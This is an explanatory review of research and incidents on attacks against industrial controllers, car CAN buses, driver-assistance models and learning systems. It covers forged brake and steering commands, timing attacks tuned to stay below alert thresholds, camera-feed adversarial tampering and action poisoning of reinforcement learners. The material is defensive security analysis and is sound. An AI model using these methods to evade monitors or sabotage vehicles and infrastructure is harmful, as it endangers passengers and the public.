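In January 2024, attackers cut off the heating to more than 600 apartment buildings in the Ukrainian city of Lviv. Repairs took almost two days, in sub-zero temperatures. Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara (2024) link the attack to FrostyGoop, a program that reads and changes values in industrial controllers. Their analysis for the industrial security company Dragos, *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems*, is based on their own study of the program and on details from Ukraine's security service.

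The attackers may have entered the heating company's network as early as April 2023, nine months before the outage. In January they replaced the controllers' firmware with an older version that lacked the monitoring functions the company used, so the operators could no longer see what was happening. The attackers also made the controllers report false measurements. According to SecurityWeek, the controllers reported hot water when the water was cold, so the system stopped heating it.

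As in most of MITRE's cases of unauthorised commands, the attackers sent their own commands directly to the controllers instead of intercepting genuine ones. The operators could no longer monitor the system, but cold radiators would have alerted the residents, so the attack could not stay hidden for long. Graham and colleagues do not mention a learned model in the heating system.

If an attacker hides the readings, operators see a blank screen and know they have a problem, even if they don't know what it is. Plausible false readings give them no reason to send anyone to check.

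### Attacks on American controllers in 2026

Both kinds of attack appeared in the United States in 2026. In *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the FBI and six other government bodies warned that a group linked to Iran was attacking programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and similar equipment. The attackers tampered with the controllers' project files, which hold their programs and settings, and manipulated the data on operators' screens. In a few cases this disrupted operations and cost the victims money. CSIS's *The Iranian Cyber Threat to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* notes that the agencies did not confirm the number of victims.

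A group known as CyberAv3ngers has weakened alarms by rewriting safety logic, according to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026). The article summarizes *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), published in November by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. According to the summary, the group was defacing operators' screens with political messages in late 2023, and more recently it has also changed the control programs themselves and the values that operators see.

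An attacker can suppress an alarm at its source by rewriting the safety logic. For example, if the attacker raises the level at which a tank's alarm goes off, the tank can overfill even though every sensor reading is correct and every message arrives. The operators see the tank's true, high level but no warning beside it.

The attackers reached controllers that their owners had left open to the internet, and probably used the same engineering software as legitimate staff. This helped them avoid setting off a different alarm, because their traffic could pass for routine maintenance. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) describes an earlier one-day search for targets, in November 2025, in which nine computers sent 4,423 probes to 16 organisations. The group spread the probes out at random to stay below the level at which security systems report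 a scan.

Public evidence of harm is limited. ThreatRoundup notes that Unit 42 doesn't describe any water becoming unsafe. ThreatRoundup is concerned that an attacker could change a small utility's pumps or chemical dosing while the screens kept showing normal readings.

In another wave of attacks in late July 2026, the operators could hardly have missed the problem. The security company LevelBlue reports that water and wastewater organisations in at least seven states identified incidents within a few days. The attackers changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, and the operators could no longer monitor or control the equipment. Some attacks degraded water operations.

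In the 2026 reports, AI appears as a tool of the attackers. *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* (Kovacs, 2026) covers an official warning about hackers who used AI in attacks on Siemens controllers. None of these accounts describes attackers deceiving a learned model.

That could change as operators adopt learned alarm systems. In *Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense*, Spirito and Lamb (2023) describe tests on a simulated nuclear reactor in which learned models detected malfunctions and helped to choose the response. They ran 18 attacks in all, targeting the training data, the live data and the models themselves. One set of models had been tuned by hand and another automatically, and both held up about equally well.

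One of the malfunction detectors was a neural network that reconstructs the reactor's readings from learned patterns, so that a poor match suggests a fault. Such a detector depends on its incoming data as much as a human operator does. At Natanz it would have received the same 21-second loop as the control room, and unless it detected the exact repetition, its reconstruction would have matched the readings well.

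## How can a command be changed between the model and the brakes or steering?

An attacker can silence an alarm just by stopping a message. Making a car brake, accelerate or steer wrongly is harder, because the actuator has to accept a false command, *u′*, while the real controller may still be sending the correct one, *u*. In most cars both commands would travel over the CAN bus, whose design makes the attack much easier.

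### Wiring that every unit shares

*Exploring Controller Area Networks* (Foster and Koscher, 2015) traces the CAN bus back to 1983, when Bosch began work on it. Cars were acquiring electronic control units, small computers that each manage one part of the vehicle, and these units needed to share data. After a crash, for example, the airbag unit can signal the engine unit to shut off the fuel pump. Separate wires between every pair of units would have been heavy and expensive (30 units make 435 pairs), so Bosch connected the units to one shared bus.

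Every unit on the bus receives every message. A message holds up to eight bytes of data and an identifier, which normally shows the kind of message, such as a speed reading, but not the sender. Each unit picks out the kinds it needs. In one car that Koscher studied, the speedometer, the engine unit and the radio all used speed readings from the anti-lock brake unit, and the radio adjusted its volume to the car's speed.

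The identifier also determines which message goes first. A 0 on the wire electrically overrides a 1. When two units start sending at the same moment, each compares what it is sending with what is on the wire, and a unit that sends a 1 but reads a 0 stops and tries again later. The message with the lower identifier gets through undamaged. This only works if every unit can read the whole bus, so the lack of privacy is part of the design and a manufacturer could not easily remove it.

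Each message has a 15-bit checksum near its end, a number that the sender computes from the rest of the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the results differ. Random noise would pass this test only about once in 33,000 times. But the calculation needs no secret key, so an attacker can compute a correct checksum for a false message, and the original design contains no other proof of where a message came from. The brake unit therefore cannot distinguish a command from a compromised radio from one sent by the real controller.

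An attacker on the bus therefore has most of the powers that Dolev and Yao gave their saboteur, since they can read everything and send anything in anyone's name, but they can't easily block a message. A genuine command reaches all the units at once, so an attacker on the same wire isn't really in the middle, and the brakes receive both *u* and *u′*. To get the false command carried out, the attacker has to outnumber the genuine messages, destroy them, silence the unit that sends them, or change the command before it reaches the bus.

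Foster and Koscher describe how an attacker could destroy a genuine message by overwriting its checksum while it is on the wire. This requires precise timing, and it makes every receiver discard the message as damaged. They also describe some practical protection that comes from manufacturers mostly keeping the meaning of their messages secret and changing it between models. A message that opens the boot of one car may start the windscreen wipers of another. Attackers can get around this by recording the bus while someone operates the part they are interested in, so the secrecy mainly delays them.

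Attackers can often get onto the bus too easily. American law has required cars to have a diagnostic socket since 1996, and since 2008 the socket has had to work over CAN, so it usually exposes at least one of the car's main buses. Some drivers plug in a small device that reports their driving to an insurer over the mobile phone network. Foster, Koscher and others showed in 2015 that an attacker could take over one popular type of device by text message and reach the bus through it.

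### What researchers and thieves have done to real cars

Research on attacking whole cars this way largely began in 2010, with a team from the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego whose lead researchers included Koscher. Once connected to a car's internal network, the team could stop the engine and apply or release individual brakes, whatever the driver did. They also made the speedometer show 100 mph minus the car's real speed by flooding the network with false readings. Critics replied that anyone with that much access to a car could just cut a cable. A year later the same groups got in remotely, through the radio's music software, the Bluetooth connection and the unit that links the car to the mobile phone network.

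*Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) describes the pair's earlier tests on a 2010 Ford Escape and a 2010 Toyota Prius, which showed that forged messages on the bus could turn the steering wheel. This was possible only because newer cars could park themselves or keep to their lane, which required the steering unit to accept commands from the bus.

On the Prius, Valasek and Miller also flooded the bus with messages in which the collision prevention system appeared to order braking. The real system kept sending messages that no braking was needed. The brake unit acted on whichever message arrived more often, so the attackers only had to send theirs faster.

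In 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek attacked an unaltered 2014 Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network. The car's radio was connected to both of its CAN buses only through a separate chip, so they had to replace that chip's firmware before they could send their own messages. Contradictory brake messages did not make this car brake, because the brake unit detected the conflict and switched collision prevention off entirely.

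Valasek and Miller treat this as an obstacle, and it is one for an attacker trying to cause sudden braking. But it would help an attacker who wanted AEB to fail. They could disable automatic braking by sending a few contradictory commands, without having to suppress the real one, although the driver's brake pedal would still work.

To control the Jeep's steering, the attackers first had to silence the parking unit, the real source of steering commands, with a diagnostic message. Such messages normally appear only when a mechanic is testing the car. Another diagnostic message disabled the brakes by starting a workshop routine for bleeding them. Most of the Jeep's units ignored diagnostic messages when the car was travelling faster than 5 to 10 mph, which greatly reduced the danger. The FBI's *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, a public warning issued with the American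 road safety regulator, lists attacks on the brakes and steering, and engine shutdown, as possible only at low speeds. Door locks, turn signals and the rev counter were open to attack at any speed.

That speed limit depends on the speed reading, which Valasek and Miller mention an attacker might be able to forge. Not every car has an effective limit. Foster and Koscher thought that an attacker who got past the often weak locks on diagnostic functions could take control of the brakes at high speed. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

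Criminals have since used message injection to steal cars. *The CAN Injection attack* (Tindell, 2023) describes how thieves took a Toyota RAV4 belonging to Ian Tabor, a car security researcher. They reached the bus through the wiring behind a headlight and connected a device hidden in the case of a portable loudspeaker. The device forged the smart-key unit's message that the owner's key is present, and the car unlocked and started. That message travelled inside the car without cryptographic protection, although the radio link between the key and the car was strongly protected.

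The device's modified electronics also blocked competing messages by holding the bus in a state where no other single unit could transmit. Receivers could still acknowledge the forged messages, because several units responding together could overpower the device. According to Tindell, dark-web sites sell such devices for many makes of car. The theft involved the doors and the immobiliser, not the brakes.

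In all these cases the attackers invented commands. None altered a decision that a driver assistant had made, which would have required them to follow what the assistant was doing from moment to moment.

### Changing commands only at dangerous moments

In *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022) built a simulated attack that changes commands between the model and the brakes or steering. They targeted OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistant from Comma.ai that works with more than 150 car models. OpenPilot uses learned models to recognise lanes and other vehicles, then steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver is supposed to stay alert.

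Zhou and colleagues assumed that the attacker had placed a malicious program in the car, for instance through a compromised software update. The program repeats four steps:

1. It reads the car's speed, its position in the lane, and the distance and relative speed of the car in front. OpenPilot's parts share these data internally in a public format.
2. It checks whether the current situation matches an entry in a table of dangerous situations.
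3. If one matches, it replaces OpenPilot's command with the one that is dangerous in that situation.
4. It recalculates the checksum, so that the altered message looks valid.

The table came from a standard safety analysis method in which engineers ask when an otherwise normal action would cause harm. Headway is the distance to the car in front divided by the following car's speed.

| Situation | False command | Hazard |
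|---|---|---|
| Headway is at or below a safe minimum of 2 to 3 seconds, and the gap is closing | Accelerate | The car gets too close to the one in front |
| Headway is above the minimum, the gap isn't closing, and the car is moving faster than a threshold of 20 to 35 mph | Brake | The car stops on an open road and may be hit from behind |
| The left edge of the lane is within 10 cm, and the car is above a similar speed threshold | Steer left | The car leaves its lane |
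| The right edge of the lane is within 10 cm, and the car is above the same threshold | Steer right | The car leaves its lane |

The table depends only on what a driver assistant is for, so it would suit any assistant with the same functions.

The false commands also had to look ordinary. OpenPilot limits acceleration to 2 m/s² and braking to 3.5 m/s², and the attack stayed within both. It kept steering changes to 0.25° and the car's speed to at most 10% above the speed the driver had set. To stay within the speed cap, the program predicted the car's speed 10 milliseconds ahead using a Kalman filter like the one in the collision warning system.

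Even gentle commands can cause a collision if they come at the right time. Suppose the car is doing 60 mph, 50 metres behind another doing 35 mph. The gap is closing at 11.2 m/s, and braking at 3.5 m/s² would match the speeds after the gap had shrunk by about 18 metres. If the attacker only withheld the braking, then after about 2.9 seconds braking at that rate could no longer prevent a collision. If the attacker also accelerated the car at 2 m/s² until it reached the cap of 66 mph, that point would come after about 1.8 seconds. If the car in front were 200 metres away, neither action would do any harm in that time.

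The experiments ran in CARLA, the driving simulator that Ma and colleagues had also used. The car started 50, 70 or 100 metres behind a slower vehicle and approached it at 60 mph. The vehicle in front drove steadily at 35 or 50 mph, slowed from 50 to 35, or sped up from 35 to 50. Zhou and colleagues tried six combinations of false commands and repeated each set-up 20 times, for a total of 1,440 runs of 50 seconds each.

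The attack led to a hazard in 83.4% of the runs, and 99.7% of those hazards came without any alert. The car crashed in 44.5% of the runs. An attack with random timing caused hazards in 39.8% of 14,400 runs. Without an attack there were no hazards, although the car crossed a lane line about once every two seconds.

OpenPilot's forward collision warning should have exposed the changed commands, but it never went off during the attacks. The warning triggers only when OpenPilot's brake command exceeds a threshold, and the attacks kept the command below it.

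The averages hide large differences between the commands:

| False command | Runs with a hazard | Runs with a crash | Average time from attack to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 66.7% | 66.7% | 5.0 s |
| Brake | 96.2% | 0% | 2.8 s |
| Steer left | 37.5% | 0.4% | 1.3 s |
| Steer right | 100% | 100% | 1.4 s |
| Accelerate and steer | 100% | 100% | 1.5 s |
| Brake and steer | 100% | 0% | 2.8 s |

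Steering is the most worrying target because the hazard arrives so fast. Zhou and colleagues put a driver's average reaction time at 2.5 seconds, and the car leaves its lane before then. Attacks that steered the car right succeeded every time, partly because the road curved left and the car started in a lane near the right-hand guardrail. Steering left on the same road almost never caused a crash.

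### How much of the effect came from timing

It is tempting to read the gap between 83.4% and 39.8% as the value of choosing the right moment. The comparison isn't that clean, because the two attacks also differed in how long they lasted and how strong the false commands were. Zhou and colleagues tested some intermediate versions, which help to separate these:

| Start | Length | Strength of the commands | Hazards | Crashes | Runs with an alert |
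|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random, 0.5 to 2.5 s | Fixed | 39.8% | 22.9% | 22.6% |
| Random | 2.5 s | Fixed | 53.5% | 35.8% | 24.0% |
| Chosen | Random, 0.5 to 2.5 s | Fixed | 26.9% | 23.1% | 14.6% |
| Chosen | Chosen | Fixed | 76.6% | 55.0% | 9.9% |
| Chosen | Chosen | Adjusted to stay within the limits | 83.4% | 44.5% | 0.3% |

Oddly, attacks with a well-chosen start and a random length did worse than attacks that were random in both respects, which Zhou and colleagues don't explain. The big increase, from 26.9% to 76.6%, comes when the attacker also chooses the length. I think a well-chosen start helps little if the attack ends too soon. Their plotted example of false acceleration is consistent with this. Attacks that began before about 24 seconds into the run had no effect, however long they lasted, and later ones still had to last at least 1.5 seconds.

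When the attacker kept commands within the limits, the share of runs with an alert fell from 9.9% to 0.3%, but the share with a crash also fell, from 55.0% to 44.5%. Most of the drop in crashes came from steering left, where the gentler command almost never caused a crash.

The weakest part of Zhou and colleagues' experiment is the simulated driver, an alert person who takes control 2.5 seconds after noticing something wrong. The driver responds to OpenPilot's alerts, to braking, acceleration or steering beyond the limits, and to a speed more than 10% above the set speed. The attack was designed to stay within those same limits, so the driver had almost nothing to react to and prevented only one hazard in 1,440 runs.

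Real drivers also look at the road. If the car speeds up towards the vehicle ahead, they have 5.0 seconds on average before the hazard, which is enough time for many people to brake. A car slowing to a stop on an empty road would also be hard to miss. The 83.4% figure is therefore probably too high for acceleration and braking commands, but it may not be for steering, because even a driver who saw the problem at once would react too late.

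When the false commands were stronger and the simulated driver noticed them, the driver's intervention prevented the original hazard in 83.3% of the false-acceleration runs, but new hazards appeared in 66.7%, for example because the car had stopped in the middle of a lane.

The simulation also left out AEB and the checks in the firmware of Panda, the adapter that connects OpenPilot to a car. Zhou and colleagues chose their commands to satisfy Panda's limits, so they expect the attack to pass those checks, but they didn't test this. The absence of AEB matters more, because AEB might have prevented many of the crashes caused by false acceleration, provided that its own commands reached the brakes. It would have been less use against a car steering into a guardrail. (Whether limits on commands make a good defence is a question for later.)

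### Rewriting the output compared with fooling the model

Simulations leave open whether man-in-the-middle attacks work on hardware and how they compare with adversarial examples on the same vehicle. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, tested both kinds of attack on small robot cars that follow a track. A neural network uses the camera image to predict the point on the road the car should aim for, and a simple controller turns that point's horizontal position into a steering command.

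Each run lasted 13 seconds, with 5 seconds of normal driving and then 8 under attack, and each attack had 10 trials. To alter the output, the researchers intercepted the network's prediction before it reached the motor controller and replaced it with another value. For the adversarial examples, they changed the pixels of the image just before the network received it. The single-step version calculates one change that increases the network's error. The iterative version, projected gradient descent (PGD), refines the change over ten rounds and must run the network forwards and backwards in each.

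Steering deviation is the difference between the steering value during the attack and its average in normal driving, on the car's own steering scale.

| Attack | Steering deviation | Extra processing time | Drop in frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | – | – |
| Altered output | 0.72 | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Iterative adversarial example | 0.42 | 3,360% | 68.5% |
| Synthetic image in place of the camera's | 0.34 | 9.0% | 0.8% |
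| False lane lines projected onto the track | 0.27 | −6.5% | −4.0% |
| Single-step adversarial example | 0.27 | 23.8% | 21.1% |
| Delayed camera frames | 0.07 | 1,317% | 75.4% |

Altering the output took almost no computing because the attacker only had to replace a number. The iterative attack needed so much computing that it overwhelmed the car's processor and slowed the car's decision-making while steering it wrongly. Anyone monitoring the processor would notice the slowdown at once, whereas altering the output would leave the processing time looking normal.

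The steering figures are much less informative than the costs. An attacker who rewrites the output chooses the new value, so the deviation of 0.72 mostly reflects the value the researchers picked. It also varied widely between trials, with a standard deviation of 0.71. Its 95% confidence interval, 0.23 to 1.22, contains the entire interval for the iterative attack, 0.32 to 0.52. This was the only attack in the table that didn't produce a statistically significant change in steering, probably because ten trials are too few for something so variable. Nguyen and colleagues warn against ranking the attacks by severity.

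The comparison of processing times can also mislead, because the researchers calculated the adversarial images on the car, frame by frame, while it was driving. An attacker who prepares a deceptive sign does the calculation in advance, and the projected lane lines in the table added no processing time.

The set-up also limits what the experiment shows. The cars moved at roughly walking pace (1 to 2 m/s), had a single camera and ran without any special defences. The low speed is probably one reason delayed frames had so little effect, since a car at 1.5 m/s travels only 75 centimetres in half a second. Nguyen and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already broken into the car's software and knew everything about the model. They measured steering values, not whether the car left the track or hit anything. The experiment therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that an attacker already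 inside the car's software needs far less computation to rewrite the output than to generate adversarial images live.

### Planning several steps ahead

The table used by Zhou and colleagues pairs each situation with one false command, but it doesn't cover how an attacker might steer a car into a vulnerable situation. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026), a preprint from November, sets out a way to calculate this.

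One paper describes the system as a set of states with actions that lead from one to another. Its example is a self-driving car with six states: stopped, accelerating, lane keeping, decelerating, passing and parking. The attacker wants the car to stop and can try to cause one action in each state. If the attempt fails, the car does what it would have done anyway.

This makes the attacker's task a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions in which each choice changes the probabilities of what happens next. If the car is in state *s* and the attacker aims for action *a†*, the probability that the next state is *s′* is

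*T̃*(*s*, *a†*, *s′*) = *α* · 1{*a†* leads from *s* to *s′*} + (1 − *α*) · Σₐ *P*(*a*|*s*) · 1{*a* leads from *s* to *s′*}.

Here *α* is the attacker's chance of success with that action in that state, and *P*(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the car would choose action *a* without interference. The term 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The prime in *s′* marks the next state, not tampering. Suppose the car is decelerating and would stop 30% of the time without interference, and the attacker can force a stop with probability 0.4. The chance that it stops is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58.

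The attacker scores 1 whenever the car is in the target state and 0 otherwise, and a discount factor *γ* below 1 makes later scores count for less. With *γ* = 0.9, a score five steps from now counts for 0.59 of one now, so the attacker prefers to reach the target state soon. Standard methods can then find the best policy, a rule that gives the best action to attempt in every state.

An attacker's best action now can depend on how vulnerable the car will be later. Suppose an attacker can push the car from lane keeping into decelerating with probability 0.9, and from there force a stop with probability 0.2. The attacker can instead push it into parking with probability 0.5, and from there force a stop with probability 0.8. Counting only forced moves, the route through decelerating succeeds within two steps 18% of the time and the route through parking 40%, so the attacker should try parking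 first, even though that push is less likely to work. Choi and colleagues make this point with the same two routes. They write that the attacker favours the state with the smaller chance of a forced stop, but this looks like a slip, since their formula implies the larger.

The attack also depends on how the car normally responds to obstacles. If it tends to slow down, the attacker can make it detect a minor obstacle and wait for it to stop. A car that usually overtakes would drive around the false obstacle, so the attacker would need to fake something more elaborate, such as a blockage across several lanes.

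Choi and colleagues consider an attacker who fools the models in each state by manipulating their input data. But the formula doesn't depend on how the attacker causes the action, so it would also cover an attacker who rewrites commands. Such an attacker might succeed nearly every time. If *α* is 1 everywhere, the best plan is simply the shortest path through the states to the target.

Choi and colleagues present the paper as work in progress. They report no tests on a vehicle or in a driving simulator, and they assume that the attacker knows the full set of states and has a fixed chance of success in each. They also assume that a failed attempt leaves the car's behaviour unchanged, but acknowledge that a real attempt might produce some other action that neither side intended. For example, when Valasek and Miller sent the Jeep commands to brake, it switched off collision prevention.

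## What does a system do when its feedback is false?

When an attacker changes a car's braking command, accurate speed readings still show that the car isn't slowing as it should. In Herpig's example, a broken brake reports deceleration, so the system loses that evidence.

### A dead brake that reports deceleration

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), an obstacle is 50 metres ahead, and the controller commands "brake at 6 m/s²". A car braking at a constant rate *a* from a speed *v* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*), so this car should stop in 400/12 = 33.3 metres, with 16.7 metres to spare. But the brake does nothing, while the feedback reports a deceleration of 6 m/s².

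The outcome depends on how the controller tracks the distance. Suppose it measured the 50 metres once, at the start, and now calculates the remaining distance from the reported speed. After *t* seconds, it calculates a speed of 20 − 6*t* m/s and a remaining distance of 50 − 20*t* + 3*t*² metres. The car is still travelling at 20 m/s, so the real distance is 50 − 20*t* metres.

| Time | Calculated speed | Real speed | Calculated distance | Real distance |
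|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 50 m | 50 m |
| 0.5 s | 17 m/s | 20 m/s | 40.75 m | 40 m |
| 1 s | 14 m/s | 20 m/s | 33 m | 30 m |
| 1.5 s | 11 m/s | 20 m/s | 26.75 m | 20 m |
| 2 s | 8 m/s | 20 m/s | 22 m | 10 m |
| 2.5 s | 5 m/s | 20 m/s | 18.75 m | 0 m |

After 2.5 seconds the car hits the obstacle, still travelling at 20 m/s. According to the controller's figures, it is travelling at 5 m/s, has 18.75 metres left, and needs another 2.1 metres to stop.

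The error in the distance is 3*t*², so it starts small. A backup brake of the same strength would have to take over while 33.3 metres remained, which means within 0.83 seconds. At that moment the calculated distance is 35.4 metres, only 2.1 metres too long. By the time the error in the distance is obvious, the car can no longer stop. (A second sensor that measured the distance afresh could rescue the car, but only if something compared the two in time.)

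Feedback normally prevents this kind of accident. A simple controller corrects its command by a fraction *k* of the difference between the deceleration it wants and the one it gets:

new command = old command + *k* × (6 − reported deceleration).

If worn brakes deliver only 4 m/s² and *k* is 0.5, the next command is 7 m/s², and the command keeps rising until the car slows at the intended rate. If the brake failed completely but the feedback was accurate, the difference between intended and measured deceleration would be 6 m/s², and the command would soon reach its limit. The controller could then detect the fault, because the car would keep its speed under maximum braking, and switch to another brake or warn the driver.

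With the false report, the difference is 6 − 6 = 0 and the command never changes. Tuning the controller to react more strongly wouldn't help, because *k* multiplies zero. An attacker can also weaken a working brake by overstating the deceleration as 8 m/s². The difference is then −2, and the controller eases off the brake.

### Wheels that turn at the wrong speed

A test bench at the University of Florida shows a controller making the wrong correction when its feedback is false. *Hands-on Exploration and Learning Platform for Automotive Wheel Speed Sensor Attacks* (Yedla Ravi and Ray, 2025) describes the bench, in which a motor turns a wheel shaft fitted with a ring of magnets. A sensor counts the magnets as they pass, and the controller adjusts the motor to keep the wheel at a set speed. An electromagnet beside the sensor imitates passing magnets, and a second sensor beyond the electromagnet's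 reach records the real speed.

With the wheel set to 120 revolutions per minute, the results were as follows:

| Attack | Speed the controller received | Real speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 rpm | 120 rpm |
| False low reading | 60 rpm | 200 rpm |
| False high reading | 240 rpm | 90 rpm |
| Jammed sensor | 0 rpm | 500 rpm |

The electromagnet jams the sensor by switching so fast that it is effectively always on. Its field masks the ring, so the sensor detects no movement. The controller then increases the throttle until the wheel reaches 500 rpm, the bench's safety limit. Every part of the bench except the sensor works properly, but the controller's corrections drive the wheel away from the set speed.

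The bench is a one-wheel teaching tool, so its exact speeds are a poor guide to how a car would behave. The speeds also depend on the type of controller. A controller that kept adding throttle for as long as any error remained would have reached the limit at a false reading of 60 as well.

Shoukry, Martin and colleagues had earlier carried out such an attack on real car parts (*Noninvasive Spoofing Attacks For Anti-lock Braking Systems*, 2013). A locked wheel slides and grips the road less well, so anti-lock brakes compare each wheel's speed with the car's and release the brake on a wheel that turns too slowly.

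The researchers mounted two wheel-speed sensors from a Mazda around the car's toothed ring, which they turned with a motor. They attacked one sensor and used the other to record the true speed. In the cruder attack, a thin coil next to the sensor added its own magnetic field to the ring's. The reading changed, but it didn't match the speed the attacker wanted, because the ring still affected the sensor.

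For the precise attack, the device first measured the ring's field and cancelled it, then added a false one. Cancelling the field is difficult because, in a car, the anti-lock system would react to the false reading by changing the brake force, which would change the wheel's speed and therefore the field to be cancelled. The attacker therefore needs a feedback loop too, and Shoukry and colleagues compared three designs before choosing one that a small processor could run. The attacked sensor then reported almost exactly the speeds the attacker chose. The speeds in the published plots stay below 140 rpm, or about 17 km/h for a wheel with a two-metre circumference.

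In a simulation run in CarSim, an industrial driving simulator, a driver sees a patch of ice and brakes. At that moment, the right rear wheel's sensor starts to report a speed of zero. The anti-lock system responds as it would to a locked wheel and applies no brake there. The other three wheels slow down, the right rear wheel keeps spinning, and the car slides off the road, even though all four brakes work and only one of the four sensor readings is false.

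Shoukry and colleagues didn't try the attack on a moving car, and their device handled only the older, passive type of sensor. The newer type contains three sensing elements, and an attacker would have to cancel the field at each. The attacker would also have to fit the coil into a gap a few millimetres wide at the wheel. But because this is a physical attack, with *y′* = *y*, the attacker wouldn't need to touch the sensor's wiring or alter a message.

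### Pictures altered on the way from the camera

Camera images are feedback as well as input, because each new image shows the result of the previous command. An attacker with access to the cable between the camera and the model can alter the images without tampering with either one.

Researchers have built such a device from a small single-board computer. It reads images from a USB camera, adds a faint pattern and passes them on, while appearing to the receiving system as an ordinary camera. The researchers calculated the pattern beforehand from 30 seconds of simulated driving on one map. Their target was YOLO, the family of networks that Ma and colleagues' simulated car used to find vehicles. With the pattern, the network drew an average of 346 boxes around supposed objects on the map used for the calculation, and between 25 and 100 on six other maps. The tests didn't connect the network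 to any brakes, but a car that detected hundreds of objects on an open road would probably stop, and its passengers would soon know that something was wrong.

Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, designed a much less conspicuous attack and tested it on a complete driving system. They assumed that encryption protected the CAN bus, so that the attacker couldn't change commands, but that the camera's link had no such protection. Their program, RoboTack, works in four steps:

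1. It finds objects in the camera images and selects the vehicle or pedestrian closest to the car.
2. It picks a deception that suits the situation. An object in the car's lane can appear to move out of the lane or vanish, and one beside the lane can appear to move in.
3. A small neural network predicts how much of the car's safety margin would be left after a given number of altered images. If too little would be left, the attack begins.
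4. It alters pixels so that the object's detected position shifts sideways over several images, then keeps it there.

RoboTack is a man-in-the-middle attack that delivers adversarial examples. Each sideways shift stays within one standard deviation of the detector's ordinary error. The Kalman filter that tracks the object can average out ordinary errors because they fall on both sides of the true position, whereas the attacker's all push in the same direction. (Whether a statistical test could still pick them out is a separate question.)

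The target was Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, running in the LGSVL simulator. The simulated car had two cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but no radar. In most runs the car travelled at 45 km/h, and the cameras delivered 15 images a second.

| Situation | Deception | Images altered (median) | Runs | Emergency braking | "Accidents" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
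| Slower car ahead | It vanishes | 48 | 101 | 53.5% | 31.7% |
| Slower car ahead | It leaves the lane | 65 | 185 | 37.3% | 17.3% |
| Pedestrian crossing | They vanish | 14 | 144 | 94.4% | 82.6% |
| Pedestrian crossing | They leave the lane | 32 | 138 | 97.8% | 84.1% |
| Parked car | It enters the lane | 48 | 148 | 94.6% | – |
| Pedestrian beside the lane | They enter the lane | 24 | 135 | 78.5% | – |

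The last two rows have no accidents because the lane was actually empty, although needless emergency braking can also injure passengers. In the other four rows, 299 of 568 runs (52.6%) ended in an accident. The car attempted emergency braking in all 299, so it detected the danger, but too late.

Across the pooled runs, the accident rate was 83% for pedestrians and 22% for vehicles. Jha and colleagues report 84.1% and 31.7%, the rates for the more successful deception in each case. They attribute the higher rate for pedestrians to the lidar, which detected vehicles from further away than pedestrians. Only the camera could detect a distant pedestrian, and fourteen altered images, less than a second's worth, were enough to deceive the system.

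For these figures, the researchers counted an accident whenever a car's safety margin fell below four metres. The safety margin is the free distance ahead minus the distance needed for a comfortable stop. They used this threshold because the simulator stopped whenever objects came closer than four metres. An accident here need not be a collision, since some of these cars might have avoided contact by braking harder.

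They also report that RoboTack forced emergency braking 33 times as often as random attacks, which did so in 2.3% of 131 runs. That comparison overstates the program's advantage, because the random attacks took place in a different scenario and often targeted an object or used a deception that couldn't cause harm. A fairer test kept the same situations and deceptions and randomized only when the attack started and how long it lasted. Accidents occurred in 5.1% of those runs and emergency braking in 27.0%. Choosing when and for how long to attack therefore made accidents about ten times as common, a larger effect than Zhou and colleagues found for changed commands.

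### Crediting the wrong action

None of the systems so far learned while running. In one that does, misleading feedback also becomes training data.

In reinforcement learning, a program (the learner) tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. This requires matching each reward to the action that produced it. If an attacker replaces the learner's action *u* with a different action *u′* on its way to the machine, the learner receives an accurate report of the result of *u′* but records it as the result of *u*.

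*Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) gives the example of a car that is set to steer 90 degrees to the left, but steers 100 because an attacker applies force to the wheel. The car then records the outcome of steering 100 degrees as the outcome of steering 90. According to the paper, this has the same effect on learning as editing the action in the learner's memory, though a memory edit would be much easier to prevent.

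Liu and Lai (2021), in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, named this action poisoning and worked out what it can achieve. Take a car that is learning how to approach a crossing and can brake either hard or gently. Hard braking earns 0.8 on average because the car stops in time, and gentle braking earns 0.4. An attacker who wants the car to learn gentle braking can swap the two:

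| The learner chooses | The car does | The learner records |
|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | Brakes gently | Hard braking earns 0.4 |
| Brake gently | Brakes hard | Gentle braking earns 0.8 |

The learner soon settles on gentle braking. The car is quite safe during the attack because the attacker turns each gentle command into a hard one. It becomes dangerous when the attacker stops and the learner's commands take effect as given, at least until the learner has relearned. Liu and Lai mention two drawbacks for the attacker: the reward doesn't fall during the attack, and the attacker has to intervene at almost every step.

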